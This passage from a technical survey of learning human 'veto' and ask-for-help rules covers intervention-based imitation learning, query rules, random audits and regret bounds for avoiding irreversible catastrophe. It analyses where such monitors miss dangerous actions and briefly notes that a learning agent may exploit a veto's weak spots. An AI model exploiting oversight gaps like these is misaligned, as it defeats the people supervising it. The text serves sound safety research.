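The first two rules amount to a veto, because they sort actions into acceptable and unacceptable. Spencer and colleagues prove that yes-or-no feedback alone, such as a log of emergency stops, is enough to find a policy that stays within acceptable behaviour nearly as well as the best in its class. They also show that a policy trained only on recoveries, as in HG-DAgger, can be arbitrarily bad at avoiding the need for them, because it learns only how to recover.

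EIL and HG-DAgger were tested on a one-tenth-scale car that had to take a sharp right turn, with a human ready to take over. EIL labeled the last 15 steps before each takeover as bad. HG-DAgger stopped colliding sooner, after 560 steps, of which the human drove 223. EIL needed 1,120 steps, of which the human drove 311. But the final HG-DAgger policy weaved and jerked, because most of its data came from sudden rescues. Its steering was about 90% jerkier than the human's, while EIL's was about 18% jerkier.

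In a simulated version of the task, the researchers varied how readily the expert intervened. An intermediate level worked best, because stepping in too early kept the learner away from informative mistakes and waiting too long gave it too little to learn from.

### Giving interventions more weight

Mandlekar and colleagues also keep the robot's own steps, for a different reason. A policy retrained without them may behave quite differently from the old one and make new mistakes in situations where nobody has corrected it. Including them keeps the new policy's behavior close to the old one's, so it returns to the situations for which it has corrections.

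Routine steps can far outnumber corrections in the training data, so Intervention Weighted Regression (IWR) draws half of each training batch from human interventions and half from the robot's own actions. If the human was in control 10% of the time, each human step counts nine times as much as each robot step. On two simulated tasks, threading a rod through a hole and loading a coffee machine, policies trained this way did better than those trained on the same number of samples from full demonstrations.

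A separate comparison suggests that the weighting can matter a lot. In *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, Li, Peng and Zhou (2022) trained simulated cars with one person supervising and tested them on unfamiliar roads. Cars trained with IWR reached their destination in 64% of episodes, compared with 4% for HG-DAgger. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

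For a veto, the equivalent is giving "block" examples more weight. If 1% of examples are blocks, drawing equal numbers of each kind makes a block count 99 times as much as an "allow". For a classifier with accurate probabilities, this has the same effect as lowering the blocking threshold from 0.5 to 0.01. Reweighting may help a network learn from rare examples, but it can't identify which "allow" labels are wrong.

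### Correcting for late reactions

Zhu and colleagues measured how much late interventions hurt HG-DAgger's performance. They used a simulated humanoid robot and a computer program as the expert, which let them control how much error built up before each intervention. With equal amounts of data, the learner's average reward was 4,165 with short delays, 3,714 with medium ones and 3,343 with long ones. Late interventions teach a policy to recover from a large error just before it causes a failure, but not to avoid the error.

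Their remedy is to ask people how late they were. After an intervention, or once all the data are in, the person picks one of four levels:

1. The agent had made a minor mistake.
2. It would have crashed within about ten steps.
3. It needed rescuing immediately.
4. It had crashed, or the person could no longer save it.

The levels make it possible to compare stretches of driving. If the person was at least as tolerant during a stretch that ended in a takeover as during one that didn't, the stretch with the takeover must contain more total error. From many such pairs, a model learns how much error each action contributes, so it can identify which actions led to a takeover.

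Zhu and colleagues tested this method, Learning from Delayed Intervention (LfDI), with human experts in three driving simulations. The table shows how often the trained car crashed, left the road or drove on the wrong side.

| Task | HG-DAgger | EIL | LfDI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 85% | 100% | 34% |
| Roundabout | 36% | 30% | 24% |
| Intersection | 45% | 44% | 40% |

On the highway, treating silence as approval was worse than ignoring it. The EIL car had learned that the moments before a late takeover were acceptable, so it drove fastest and always crashed. LfDI's advantage there came partly from extra unsupervised drives, in which every crash counted as a level 4 failure. Without those drives, its failure rate was 50%. When the researchers replaced people's own answers with the tolerance level they had asked for in advance, the rate was 58%.

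Applying this to vetoes would take little effort, since the overseer would only have to mark each block as prompt or late. But the highway result came from more than 2,200 interventions, and few overseers will see that many dangerous actions.

Delay can also put the blame on a good action. Li, Peng and Zhou noticed that an agent may already be correcting its mistake when the human takes over, so a penalty at that moment punishes the correction. They made the penalty depend on how far the agent's action differed from the human's:

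C(s, a_n) = 1 − cos(a_n, a_h),

where a_n is the agent's action, a_h is the human's, and the cosine is 1 when the two point in the same direction. An agent that was already braking when the human braked therefore pays almost nothing. With this penalty, the car completed 83% of test drives. With a fixed penalty for every takeover, it learned to stay at the starting point and completed none, although they ran that version only once.

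### Modelling when people step in

A more general approach is to model the human's decision to intervene and work backwards from it. *RLIF* (2023) uses a simple model for its simulated experts. If the expert's action is better than the robot's by more than a margin δ, the expert intervenes with probability β. (This β is unrelated to the one in DAgger.)

This model gives a simple correction for silent mistakes. If each bad step triggers an intervention with probability β, the average number of silent bad steps before a takeover is (1 − β)/β. With β = 1/6 that is five, as in the earlier example. A classifier trained on the log then gives each action a score of β times the true probability that it deserved a veto. Dividing by β recovers that probability, and turns the 0.17 in the example back into 1. The correction assumes the overseer is equally likely to overlook every kind of danger, so if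 subtle dangers take longer to notice, their scores will still be too low.

The model in MILE, by Korkmaz and Bıyık, takes more account of what the person is thinking. The decision depends on what the person expects the robot to do next. In simplified form,

Pr(intervene) = Φ( Q(s, a_h) − E[Q(s, a_r)] − c ),

where Q is now the value of an action, a_h is what the human would do, a_r is what the human expects the robot to do, and c is the effort of intervening. E denotes an average over the actions the human thinks likely, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts any number into a probability. If the human's action is better by 2 units and c is 1, the probability of intervening is Φ(1), or 84%. If c is 3, it drops to 16%.

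Because nobody observes Q directly, MILE replaces differences in value with differences in the log-probabilities that the human's policy assigns to the actions. It then trains two networks together on the logged data, one to model the human's policy and one to model the human's expectations of the robot. The engineers set c by hand for each task.

In a test where a real robot arm had to push an eight-sided block through a closely fitting hole, MILE reached 80% success after four rounds of three supervised attempts each. The other methods, including HG-DAgger and IWR, improved little. In a study with ten people, who intervened about 30% to 40% of the time, MILE's model predicted interventions better than a plain neural network trained on earlier rounds.

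MILE uses this model only to train the robot and then discards the part that represents the human's expectations. An engineer building a veto could keep the whole model and set c to zero after training to estimate when a person would have intervened if intervening took no effort. Nobody appears to have tested this. Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that their model uses only the current state and assumes that people predict the robot accurately. Its estimates would therefore be wrong for someone who is waiting to see whether the robot recovers.

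### Sharing control during a correction

In human-gated correction of robot arms and hands, the handover itself can also disturb the task. *Hand-in-the-Loop* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes an operator wearing a sensor glove who takes over a robot hand that is holding a drill. If the operator's hand is open, the robot's hand opens too and drops the drill. The paper's system transfers only the movements the operator makes after taking over, so the robot's grip stays the same if the operator's hand is still. In one task, this cut the sudden jump in the robot hand's commands by 99.8%.

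They also compared having the human take over completely with a "copilot" mode, in which the robot keeps acting and the human adds small adjustments. An hour of either kind of correction improved the robot more than an hour of new demonstrations, and the copilot mode generally worked best. They suggest that copilot data stay closer to the situations the robot reaches by itself. They tested each policy only ten times per task.

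Smith, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *BlenDAgger*, tested a similar idea directly against HG-DAgger. During a correction, the robot carries out a weighted average of the two commands:

(1 − α) × human's action + α × robot's action.

The human's share of control rises when the human and robot disagree, when the robot is in an unfamiliar situation, or when the human pushes harder on the controls. After five rounds of corrections, a robot trained this way scooped almonds into a bag in 50% of trials, compared with 15% for HG-DAgger, and put a can away in a cupboard in 70%, compared with 40%. Each figure comes from 20 trials, and two of the paper's authors supplied the corrections.

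Blending's advantage was less consistent when 14 novices gave the corrections. Blending produced the better policy in three of four comparisons, but both methods improved less than they had with the authors' corrections. On the almond task, the HG-DAgger policy trained on the novices' corrections never succeeded.

Smith and colleagues also found that adding the stretches without intervention to the training data made the real robots worse. They think the robots' unassisted behaviour was not good enough to copy. This limits IWR's approach of imitating whatever the human let pass, but it matters less for a learned veto, because learning to allow a clumsy movement doesn't make the robot clumsier.

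Blended control also makes a veto harder to train. The human's share of control averaged about half during the authors' corrections, so a log of the executed actions would contain compromises instead of clear refusals. Such data could still be used to train a veto if the software stored the human's and the robot's commands separately.

Better corrections can't supply information that is missing from the model's input. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* ran three rounds of HG-DAgger on a simulated robot assembling furniture, adding 40 corrections per round. The corrections fixed missed insertions and faulty screwing. But when the expert's choices depended on earlier events, the robot still lined up a table leg over and over without ever inserting it, because the policy saw only two frames and couldn't tell how long it had been trying. This is another reason to give a model that imitates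 vetoes some recent history as input.

Their procedure suggests a way to fill the gaps in an intervention record, at least in a simulator. A person reviewed recordings of failed attempts and marked the moment to intervene. The researchers then reset the simulation to that moment, and the expert took over. Choosing the moment afterwards removes the reaction delay. For a veto, the person could mark the first action worth blocking, and the simulator could then run the episode with and without the block to test whether it was necessary.

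## Rules for deciding when to ask the human

In robot-gated methods, a rule decides at each step whether the machine should ask for help, so the human does not have to watch constantly. Most of these rules come from robotics, where a person who answers a request takes the controls for a while. For a learned veto, the answer could be much shorter, since the person would only allow or block one action. The veto would then have three possible outputs: allow, block and ask.

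A rule for when to ask the human determines which situations the human labels and which dangerous actions the human sees before they happen. Most of the experiments below measure how well the robot performs after training on the human's answers, and provide less evidence about how many dangerous actions the robot took without asking.

### Predicting disagreement

SafeDAgger, the earliest of these methods, predicts whether the machine is about to act differently from the expert. Zhang and Cho (2016), in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, built it for a simulated car that steered from camera images. They defined the disagreement in state s as

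e(s) = ‖π(s) − π*(s)‖²,

where π(s) is the learner's steering angle and π*(s) the expert's. A second network, the safety policy, learns to predict whether e(s) exceeds a threshold τ. They set τ to 0.0025, which means a difference of 0.05 on a steering scale from −1 to 1. About 22% of the first training examples exceeded it. Each round then goes as follows.

1. The safety policy predicts, without consulting the expert, whether e(s) is above τ.
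2. If it predicts a small disagreement, the learner drives. Otherwise the expert does.
3. The states with a predicted large disagreement join the training set, labelled with the expert's steering.
4. Both networks train again on the larger set.

The expert was a computer program with full information about the road. Before these rounds began, the car already completed its test laps when the expert could take over on request. The expert drove 7% of the time on empty roads and 11% in traffic. After three rounds, the learner could complete the laps alone.

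With a single threshold, control can pass back and forth every few steps. *LazyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) keeps SafeDAgger's rule for asking the human but changes the rule for returning control to the robot. While the human is in control, the software can compare the human's action with the one the robot would have taken, so it calculates the disagreement instead of predicting it. The robot gets control back only when the disagreement falls below a second, stricter threshold.

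They measured the burden on the human as

B = L × C + D,

where C is the number of switches of control, L the time each switch takes and D the number of actions the human performs. Ten interventions of two actions each cost 20L + 20, while two interventions of ten actions each cost only 4L + 20.

A real robot had to smooth, align and fold a piece of fabric, with human help available. It succeeded in two of ten trials with SafeDAgger's rule and eight of ten with LazyDAgger's. Control switched between the robot and the human 21 times with LazyDAgger, down from 53, but the human took 43 actions, up from 34. In both of LazyDAgger's failed trials, the robot never asked for help even though its action was far from what the human would have done, so LazyDAgger's better rule for handing control back was never used.

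When the human only judges a single action, no rule is needed for returning control to the agent, but the time the human spends switching tasks still matters. If a reviewer needs 30 seconds to understand what an agent is doing and one second to judge each action, ten questions asked separately take 310 seconds, while ten asked together about the same piece of work take 40.

### Disagreement within an ensemble

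A fixed limit on disagreement is too strict in open space and too loose beside a wall, where a small steering error can cause a crash. Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018), in *EnsembleDAgger*, therefore added a limit on doubt, the measure that HG-DAgger later used for its threshold. The learner keeps control only if

‖ā − a_h‖² ≤ τ and σ² ≤ χ,

where ā is the average action of an ensemble of networks, a_h is the expert's action, σ² is the variance among the networks, and τ and χ are the two limits. Checking the first condition requires the expert's action, so only the variance condition can work with nobody watching.

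They compared the two conditions on a simulated pendulum, with each set to let the learner act in an equally large part of the state space. The limit on disagreement let the learner act in scattered states where it happened to match the expert, and these states were often dangerous. The limit on variance kept it close to states in the training data. On a simulated running robot, the variance limit also produced a better learner for the same drop in the combined performance of learner and expert.

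This approach assumes that experts keep away from danger, so unfamiliar states are the risky ones. Menda and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption fails where an expert must often pass close to danger. It may also fail when the training data is a record of vetoes. If an overseer blocks a hundred moves towards a staircase, the area around the stairs becomes familiar, and the members of an ensemble trained on that record may agree there even when they are wrong.

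Networks can also disagree when nothing is wrong. *Diff-DAgger* (Lee, Kang and Kuo, 2024) gives the example of a robot that can go around a circle in either direction. If some networks output left and others right, the variance is high, although both routes are good. *Diff-DAgger* instead uses a diffusion policy, which produces an action by starting with random noise and removing it in stages. Its rule for asking the human has four steps.

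1. The policy generates an action for the current observation.
2. Software adds noise to that action, and the policy predicts what the noise was. The average squared error over several attempts is the denoising loss.
3. The software compares this loss with the losses on the training data. The state counts as unfamiliar if the loss is above a chosen percentile.
4. If this happens K times in a row, the robot asks for help.

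Lee and colleagues tested the rule on simulated robots that failed about half the time. They scored its predictions of failure with F1, which falls with both misses and false alarms, and the score was on average 42.7% higher than with ensemble variance. Waiting for K unfamiliar steps avoids many false alarms, but by then the robot has already carried out K − 1 suspicious actions, so a veto on catastrophic actions would need K = 1. Multiple good answers are less of a problem for vetoes than for steering, where two different angles can both be right, because a verdict is usually either right or wrong.

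### Estimating risk within a budget

Familiarity reveals little about how precise an action has to be. A feeding robot may have brought a fork to someone's mouth many times, and a small error there is still dangerous. In a second paper from the same year, Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, combined ensemble variance, which they call novelty, with an estimate of risk:

Risk(s,a) = 1 − Q(s,a).

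Q(s,a) estimates the robot's chance of completing the task after taking action a in state s, with a discount for delay. The robot asks the human for help when novelty or risk exceeds its threshold. It takes back control when its action is close to the human's and the estimated risk is below the median of past values.

Engineers choose a budget α, the share of steps on which the robot should ask, and the software sets the thresholds for novelty and risk so that a share α of each signal's past values lies above its threshold. In the main experiment α was 1% for each signal, so the total could approach 2%. Novelty triggered requests on 1.15% of steps and risk on 0.79%.

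In simulation, a robot had to pick up a ring and thread it over a cylinder, and a human operated the robot during interventions. The training figures are averages per successful episode.

| Method | Interventions in training | Human actions in training | Success alone | Success with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | – | – | 24% | – |
| SafeDAgger | 3.89 | 19.8 | 24% | 17 of 20 |
| LazyDAgger | 1.46 | 13.2 | 48% | 11 of 20 |
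| HG-DAgger | 1.49 | 20.3 | 57% | 20 of 20 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 0.88 | 43.6 | 73% | 20 of 20 |

ThriftyDAgger interrupted the human least often, but its interruptions lasted longest, and its training episodes contained more than twice as many human actions as HG-DAgger's. Some of its advantage may come from this extra data. Both of the signals it uses to decide when to ask for help seem to matter, since removing either one cut the robot's success rate when working alone to 49%.

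Ten people then supervised three simulated robots at once while playing a card-matching game. With ThriftyDAgger, they intervened 7.9 times on average and the robots completed 9.2 tasks, compared with 22.1 interventions and 3.0 completed tasks with SafeDAgger.

A budget makes sense when human time is the main constraint, but it doesn't limit how many dangerous actions the agent takes without asking. Suppose the agent moves to a new environment where 3% of its proposals are dangerous. At first, many may exceed the old thresholds. As their values enter the record, the thresholds rise until the agent again asks about roughly 1% or 2% of its actions. Even if every question then concerned a dangerous action, at least a third of the dangerous actions would go ahead without a question.

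Ablett, Marić and Kelly (2020), in *Fighting Failures with FIRE*, adjusted the rule according to its mistakes instead. They trained a classifier to distinguish the human's actions from the robot's, and the robot stopped for help after a run of steps that didn't look like the human's. The software lengthened the required run by one step after each false alarm and shortened it by three after each miss.

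These adjustments balance when false alarms are three times as common as misses. That ratio may suit a robot moving blocks, but it would have to be much higher where mistakes could cause irreversible harm. The method also registers a miss only if someone is watching and stops the robot. In three simulated tasks, FIRE usually predicted failures better than chance, but its predictions did not clearly improve with more data.

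### Rules introduced since 2025

Cai and colleagues' Adaptive Intervention Mechanism (AIM) predicts when a human would intervene. It gives each action a value, Q, which here represents the need for intervention. Training pushes Q towards −1 for the human's action, and towards +1 for the robot's action if the two actions differ by more than a set amount. Training also spreads high values back to earlier steps, so the robot can ask before it reaches the disagreement. The robot asks when Q is in the top 5% of values for its past states.

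AIM was tested on simulated driving and on a small maze of four rooms. Each method could use up to 2,000 steps of an expert's time.

| Method | Driving success | Expert's share of driving steps | Maze success |
|---|---|---|---|
| EnsembleDAgger | 60% | 55% | 38% |
| ThriftyDAgger | 58% | 21% | 42% |
| AIM | 82% | 24% | 63% |

The experts succeeded in 84% of drives and 78% of mazes. In the maze, AIM needed about 400 expert steps, compared with 2,000 for the other two methods. Driving success fell to 57% when AIM did not spread values to earlier steps. But the experts were neural networks that answered every request immediately, and Cai and colleagues did not test the method with people.

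In one driving example, ensemble variance was a poor guide to when the learner needed help. The car in front turned suddenly, which called for an intervention, but the variance stayed below the threshold. On a later curve that the learner could handle, the variance was high enough to trigger a request.

Reward-DAgger takes its signal from outside the robot's policy. Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık (2026), in *Reward-DAgger*, use a general model that watches video of the robot, reads the instruction and estimates progress on a scale from 0 to 1. They measure the trend with a rank correlation, which is −1 for a steady fall and +1 for a steady rise. The robot asks for help in either of two cases:

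- Over the last 75 steps, the correlation is below −0.9 and progress has dropped by at least 0.05, for instance because the robot dropped an object.
- Over the last 225 steps, the correlation is below zero, which usually means that the robot is stuck.

They chose these numbers in simulation and used them unchanged on four real tasks. The table shows how often the robot succeeded alone before any human corrections and after two rounds of them.

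| Task | Before | Reward-DAgger | ThriftyDAgger | Diff-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack a block | 65% | 80% | 55% | 70% |
| Put a marker in a cup | 20% | 40% | 25% | 40% |
| Move bread to a bowl | 35% | 45% | 50% | 30% |
| Empty a basket | 75% | 90% | 80% | 80% |

Each figure comes from 20 trials, so differences of five or ten points may be due to chance. In simulation, the best settings reached a balanced accuracy of at least 0.96 on each of four tasks. Balanced accuracy averages the share of failures that trigger a request and the share of successes that don't, so a score of 0.96 could still mean missing up to 8% of failures.

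Timing is a more serious problem for a veto, because the robot asks only after something has started to go wrong. Li and colleagues warn that this limits the method where the stakes are high or recovery is difficult. The method works well for a missed grasp, but if an agent has deleted a database, a drop in progress prompts it to ask too late.

In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) train a rule on how helpful past interventions were, so that the robot asks when help is likely to be useful. They report fewer unnecessary alerts and better support for novice operators. The same idea could be risky for a veto, because the rule may learn not to ask in situations where overseers have usually answered too late, even though the danger is unchanged. A veto should block the action in those situations.

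### One state under three rules

The delivery robot from the earlier example has strayed onto a loading dock its overseer never saw. It is two metres from the unguarded edge and proposes to drive ahead at full speed, which the overseer would block. The dock has the same grey floor as the corridor. The following numbers are invented to show how each rule could respond.

| Signal | Value on the dock | Asks if | Result |
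|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted disagreement | 5% chance that the overseer would object | Above 50% | No question |
| Ensemble variance | 0.10 | Above 0.05 | The robot asks |
| Task progress | Rising from 0.60 to 0.65 | Falling or stalled | No question |

The disagreement model learned from the corridor that overseers object near stairs, but no stairs are in view. The progress estimate is rising because the parcel's destination lies beyond the dock, and the estimate will stall only after the robot has fallen.

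The ensemble triggers a question because its five networks disagree, proposing 0.2, 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.0 times full speed. But this depends on what the networks happened to learn. If all of them had learned that a grey floor means a clear path, they might propose 0.9, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.0. The variance would then be about 0.002, and the robot would drive off the edge without asking.

At the top of the familiar staircase, the results could be reversed. The disagreement model was trained on many vetoes there, so it triggers a question, while the ensemble's networks may all output the same slightly excessive speed. Asking whenever either signal is high would lead to a question in both places, but would also cause more false alarms. Ablett and colleagues tried such a combination with FIRE and ensemble variance. It performed at least reasonably well in most tests, even where one of the two signals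 did poorly.

### When the query rule is confidently wrong

Every rule described here relies on a learned model, so covariate shift can affect the rule as well as the system it monitors. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, notes that thresholds for asking the human are only as effective as the estimates they use.

A rule may also miss the same things the policy misses. SafeDAgger's safety policy used features computed by the driving network instead of processing the camera image itself. If the driving network discards the faint line that marks an edge, the safety policy can't recover it.

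Suppose a veto misses 2% of dangerous actions and the query rule misses 10%. If these failures are independent, only 0.2% of dangerous actions get past both. If the same unfamiliar feature causes both failures, as many as 2% can get past, because the query rule may catch none of the actions the veto misses.

The way these methods collect data can make such errors permanent. In SafeDAgger and LazyDAgger, new labels come only from states where the robot asked for help or the human was already in control. False alarms therefore get corrected, but states the rule wrongly classified as safe get no label. Over several rounds, requests can become less frequent while these misses remain uncorrected. In Zhang and Cho's experiment, the expert's share of the driving fell over the rounds. They could call this an improvement because they also measured crashes. Fewer requests alone could equally mean that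 the rule was wrongly classifying more states as safe.

An agent that is still learning makes this worse, because it may learn to exploit the veto's weak spots, as the Road Runner agent did. If the query rule also fails at those spots, no human sees the problem and the data doesn't show it.

### Demanding no misses

Saunders and colleagues considered letting the overseer take breaks while the agent is in familiar territory. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, for example, the human could return when the agent is about to enter a new room. They wrote that the rule for calling the human "must have no false negatives". For any new kind of catastrophe, the system must either block the action itself or make sure a human is overseeing it.

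None of the experiments above shows that a rule can meet this condition. LazyDAgger's robot failed to ask in two of ten fabric trials. ThriftyDAgger's robot succeeded with help in all 20 trials, but a system that fails 13% of the time would still have about a 6% chance of passing 20 trials in a row. The results of Prakash and colleagues showed that a perfect score on held-out data is not enough either.

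No amount of testing can establish that the miss rate is exactly zero. Without assumptions about how the overseer's verdicts carry over to new situations, the only rule certain to have no misses is one that asks about or blocks every action. Proofs that a system needs to ask few questions depend on such assumptions. Requiring zero misses is still useful as a design rule because it determines what the system should do when it is unsure.

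### Blocking when in doubt

In a footnote, Saunders and colleagues suggest how this could work without a human on standby. When the system detects that an action may lead to an unfamiliar situation, it blocks the action and sends it to a person to judge later. If the person allows the action, the system can take it in future. Each judgement expands the familiar region, and no harmful outcome has to occur before an action gets a label.

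Blocking every unfamiliar action causes many false alarms. Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions a day, of which 500 look unfamiliar and five of those are dangerous. Blocking all 500 stops the five dangerous actions but also 495 harmless ones. A person could review all 500 in about seven minutes at 0.8 seconds each, but at a minute each the review would take more than eight hours, and the agent would have to work on other tasks in the meantime.

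Blocking an action also requires a safe alternative. Ablett and colleagues note that halting the robot works only for tasks with slow movements. A coding agent can usually wait for an answer, but a car on a motorway can't simply stop. If the replacement action leads to another unfamiliar state, the system may have to block again, with fewer safe options left.

Even where waiting is safe, this policy stops an action only when the model is uncertain about it. The networks in the ensemble all rated the grey floor as safe, so the robot would still drive off the loading dock.

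### Random audits

To find mistakes the veto model makes with high confidence, people have to check some of its high-confidence decisions. The simplest way is to pick allowed actions at random, each with the same chance regardless of the model's confidence, and have a person judge them without seeing the model's score.

If the veto makes one miss per 10,000 allowed actions, the probability that n random checks include at least one miss is

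1 − (1 − 0.0001)^n.

For n = 30,000 this is 95%. The overseers needed 0.8 seconds to check a frame of Pong, and at that rate 30,000 checks take about seven hours. Checking a command that requires reading some code may take closer to a minute, which would bring the total to 500 hours, or about three months of full-time work.

If the checks find no misses, the engineers can be 95% confident that the rate is below about one in 10,000. For an agent that takes a million actions a day, that still allows up to 100 misses a day. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take 3 million checks, or 50,000 hours at a minute each.

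These figures assume that the auditor recognises every miss. An auditor who recognises 80% of them needs 37,500 checks for the same 95% chance. Staying vigilant is hard here too, because a sample of 30,000 contains only three misses on average. Engineers could mix known dangerous actions into the sample to measure how many the auditor catches.

When an audit of past actions finds a miss, it can supply a label that the query rule would never have requested and a reason to search the log for similar cases, but it can't undo the harm. The audit's estimate applies only to the period the sample came from, so a new version of the agent needs a new audit.

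Checking suspicious actions at a higher rate makes an audit more efficient, as long as every action has a known, nonzero chance of being checked. Suppose a log of a million allowed actions contains 100 misses, 80 of them among the 50,000 actions with the highest danger scores. A uniform sample of 30,000 finds three misses on average. Checking 10,000 of the high-scoring actions and 20,000 of the rest finds about 16. To estimate the overall miss rate, the engineers count each miss from the high-scoring group as 5, because they checked one in 5 of those actions, and each miss from the rest as 47.5, because they checked one in 47.5. But the chance of finding at least one of the 20 low-scoring misses falls from 46% to 35%, and no query rule based on the score would reveal those misses.

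## Guarantees when one mistake is irreversible

DAgger's guarantee concerns average error, which can fall while the number of errors rises. Suppose a veto makes √T errors in T steps. Over a million steps it makes 1,000 errors, a rate of 0.1%. Over 100 million steps it makes 10,000, a rate of 0.01%. If each error has a 1% chance of causing irreparable harm, the chance of completing the first million steps without such harm is about 4 in 100,000. As with the veto that misses once in 100,000 steps, the relevant measure is the chance of at least one disaster over the whole run.

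*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies a learner that tries to maximise the chance of avoiding catastrophe. The learner can ask a human, called the mentor, what to do in the current situation. For vetoes, the mentor is the overseer.

1. A situation x_t arrives, made up of the state and the agent's proposed action.
2. The learner either chooses a verdict v_t itself or asks the overseer. If it asks, the overseer's verdict V(x_t) takes effect.
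3. If there has been no catastrophe so far, the step passes without one with probability μ_t(x_t, v_t).

The chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout is the product μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T. Nothing resets the system, so T covers its whole working life. The regret compares this product with the one the overseer would have achieved in the same situations:

R = ∏ μ_t(x_t, V(x_t)) − ∏ μ_t(x_t, v_t).

If the overseer's verdicts would avoid catastrophe with probability 99% and the learner's with probability 96%, the regret is 3 percentage points.

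The learner never observes μ, because in real life people see whether a disaster happened but not how likely it was. It therefore has to rely on the overseer's answers alone. As T grows, both its total regret and the share of steps on which it asks the overseer must approach zero. Total regret can be smaller over a longer run because the engineers choose the settings for a planned T, and a system built for a longer run is more cautious from the start.

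### Why occasional questions are not enough

In general, no learner can meet both requirements. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the share of steps on which the learner asks a question approaches zero, its worst-case regret approaches 1. In that worst case, the learner is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the overseer would certainly have avoided. This holds even if the situations are random numbers between 0 and 1 and the learner knows all of them in advance.

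The proof constructs a hard case.

1. Divide the line from 0 to 1 into f equal sections. In each, a coin toss decides whether "allow" or "block" is the right verdict. The overseer knows all the results.
2. The right verdict is always safe. The wrong one is harmless at the edges of a section and most dangerous in the middle, where it causes a catastrophe with probability 1/(2f).
3. An answer about one section reveals nothing about the others. If f is much larger than the number of questions, most sections never get one, and the learner's guesses there are wrong half the time.

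The number of sections, f, also has to be much smaller than T, because narrower sections make each error less dangerous. With f = T, even a learner that was wrong at every step would have at least about a 61% chance of surviving.

Suppose the learner asks 1,000 questions in a million steps, and there are 32,000 sections. At least 97% of the sections get no question, so the learner makes about 484,000 errors. Each error has, on average, about a 1 in 128,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, so the chance of survival is 2%. With 10,000 questions in 100 million steps and a million sections, the chance of survival is about 4 in a million.

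### Local generalisation

The learner needs some way to carry an answer over to situations it has not asked about. Plaut and colleagues assume what they call local generalisation: there is a constant L such that, for any two situations x and x′,

| μ_t(x, V(x)) − μ_t(x, V(x′)) | ≤ L × (distance between x and x′).

If the learner is in x and uses the overseer's verdict for x′, the added danger is at most L times the distance between x and x′. The verdicts can change abruptly, as long as using the wrong one near the change is nearly harmless.

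Whether this assumption holds for a veto depends on the overseer's behaviour. If a robot moves up to 0.2 metres per step, driving towards an edge is fatal within 0.2 metres of it. An overseer who blocks the move only within that distance allows it at 0.201 metres and blocks it at 0.199. These positions are only 2 millimetres apart, but copying the verdict from the first to the second is fatal, and no value of L is large enough. An overseer who blocks from one metre away gives L = 1.25 per metre, because every "allow" is at least 0.8 metres from any fatal position. A cautious overseer therefore makes the assumption easier to satisfy but leaves a less useful record.

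Computer commands are harder because a measure of distance based on their text would put some harmless commands next to disastrous ones. One stray space can turn a command that deletes a temporary folder into one that deletes everything. A later paper, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025), discusses a similar case with X-rays. Spots of 3 and 3.1 millimetres probably carry a similar risk of cancer, but if the risk did jump at 3 millimetres, a suitable description of the X-rays would have to treat the two spots as far apart.

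The learner doesn't need to know L or construct such a description, but it must accurately measure how far the current situation is from the relevant past ones. Plaut and colleagues compare this to a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs. Nobody has built one, and the novelty detectors used to decide when a robot should ask for help are far from perfect.

### Simple rules and the order of situations

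The hard case with the coin tosses satisfies local generalisation, so that assumption isn't sufficient. The trouble there is that the overseer's rule can be arbitrarily complicated. The positive result also requires the rule to belong to a known class that is simple in one of two senses:

- The class has a finite VC dimension, and the situations are not too concentrated. The VC dimension is the largest number of situations to which rules in the class can assign every possible combination of verdicts. "Not too concentrated" means that no set of situations is ever more than 1/σ times as likely as under some fixed baseline distribution.
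- The class has a finite Littlestone dimension, and the situations can come in any order. The Littlestone dimension is the number of mistakes that an opponent can force on the best possible learner by choosing each situation after seeing its earlier answers.

The second kind of simplicity, finite Littlestone dimension, is much more demanding. Rules of the form "block if the robot is closer to the edge than some distance" have VC dimension 1 but infinite Littlestone dimension, because an opponent can always pick a distance between the closest known "allow" and the farthest known "block".

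Plaut and colleagues have a separate method for rules like this on a single scale that works for any order of situations. It divides the scale into short intervals, asks one question in each interval it encounters, and splits an interval in half after using it a certain number of times. On a scale of length 1 with L = 1, their theorem implies that the method can run for a million steps, ask at most about 158,000 questions, and add at most 0.4 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe. It is still unknown whether every class with a finite VC dimension can be handled when an opponent chooses the situations.

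A simple rule isn't enough without local generalisation, either. Suppose the overseer blocks only within one hidden stretch covering 1/32,000 of the line, and any wrong verdict is fatal. A model that asks a thousand questions has about a 3% chance of finding the stretch, but a million random situations will fall inside it about 31 times.

### Act if familiar, otherwise ask

The 2025 version of the algorithm keeps a list of candidate rules, each with a weight. At each step it does the following.

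1. It chooses a provisional verdict at random, in proportion to the weights of the rules that favour each one.
2. Among the situations it asked about because they were unfamiliar, it finds the nearest one in which the overseer gave that same verdict.
3. If the distance is greater than a limit ε, it asks the overseer, applies the answer and adds it to the record.
4. Otherwise it applies the provisional verdict.
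5. On a small random share of steps, it asks regardless of familiarity and reduces the weight of every rule that disagreed with the overseer.

A provisional "allow" has to be close to an earlier "allow"; being close to an earlier "block" doesn't count. With the cautious overseer in the example above, the robot can never make the fatal move without a question if ε is below 0.8 metres. The random questions serve a similar purpose to random audits.

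The regret in the product of probabilities is at most the total danger added by the learner's wrong verdicts. The random questions limit how many wrong verdicts the learner chooses, and the familiarity check keeps the added danger of each one to at most Lε. The proof multiplies these two limits to bound the total. The linear bound for imitation learning instead counts every error as if it were as harmful as the worst one.

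Let n be the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the best settings give

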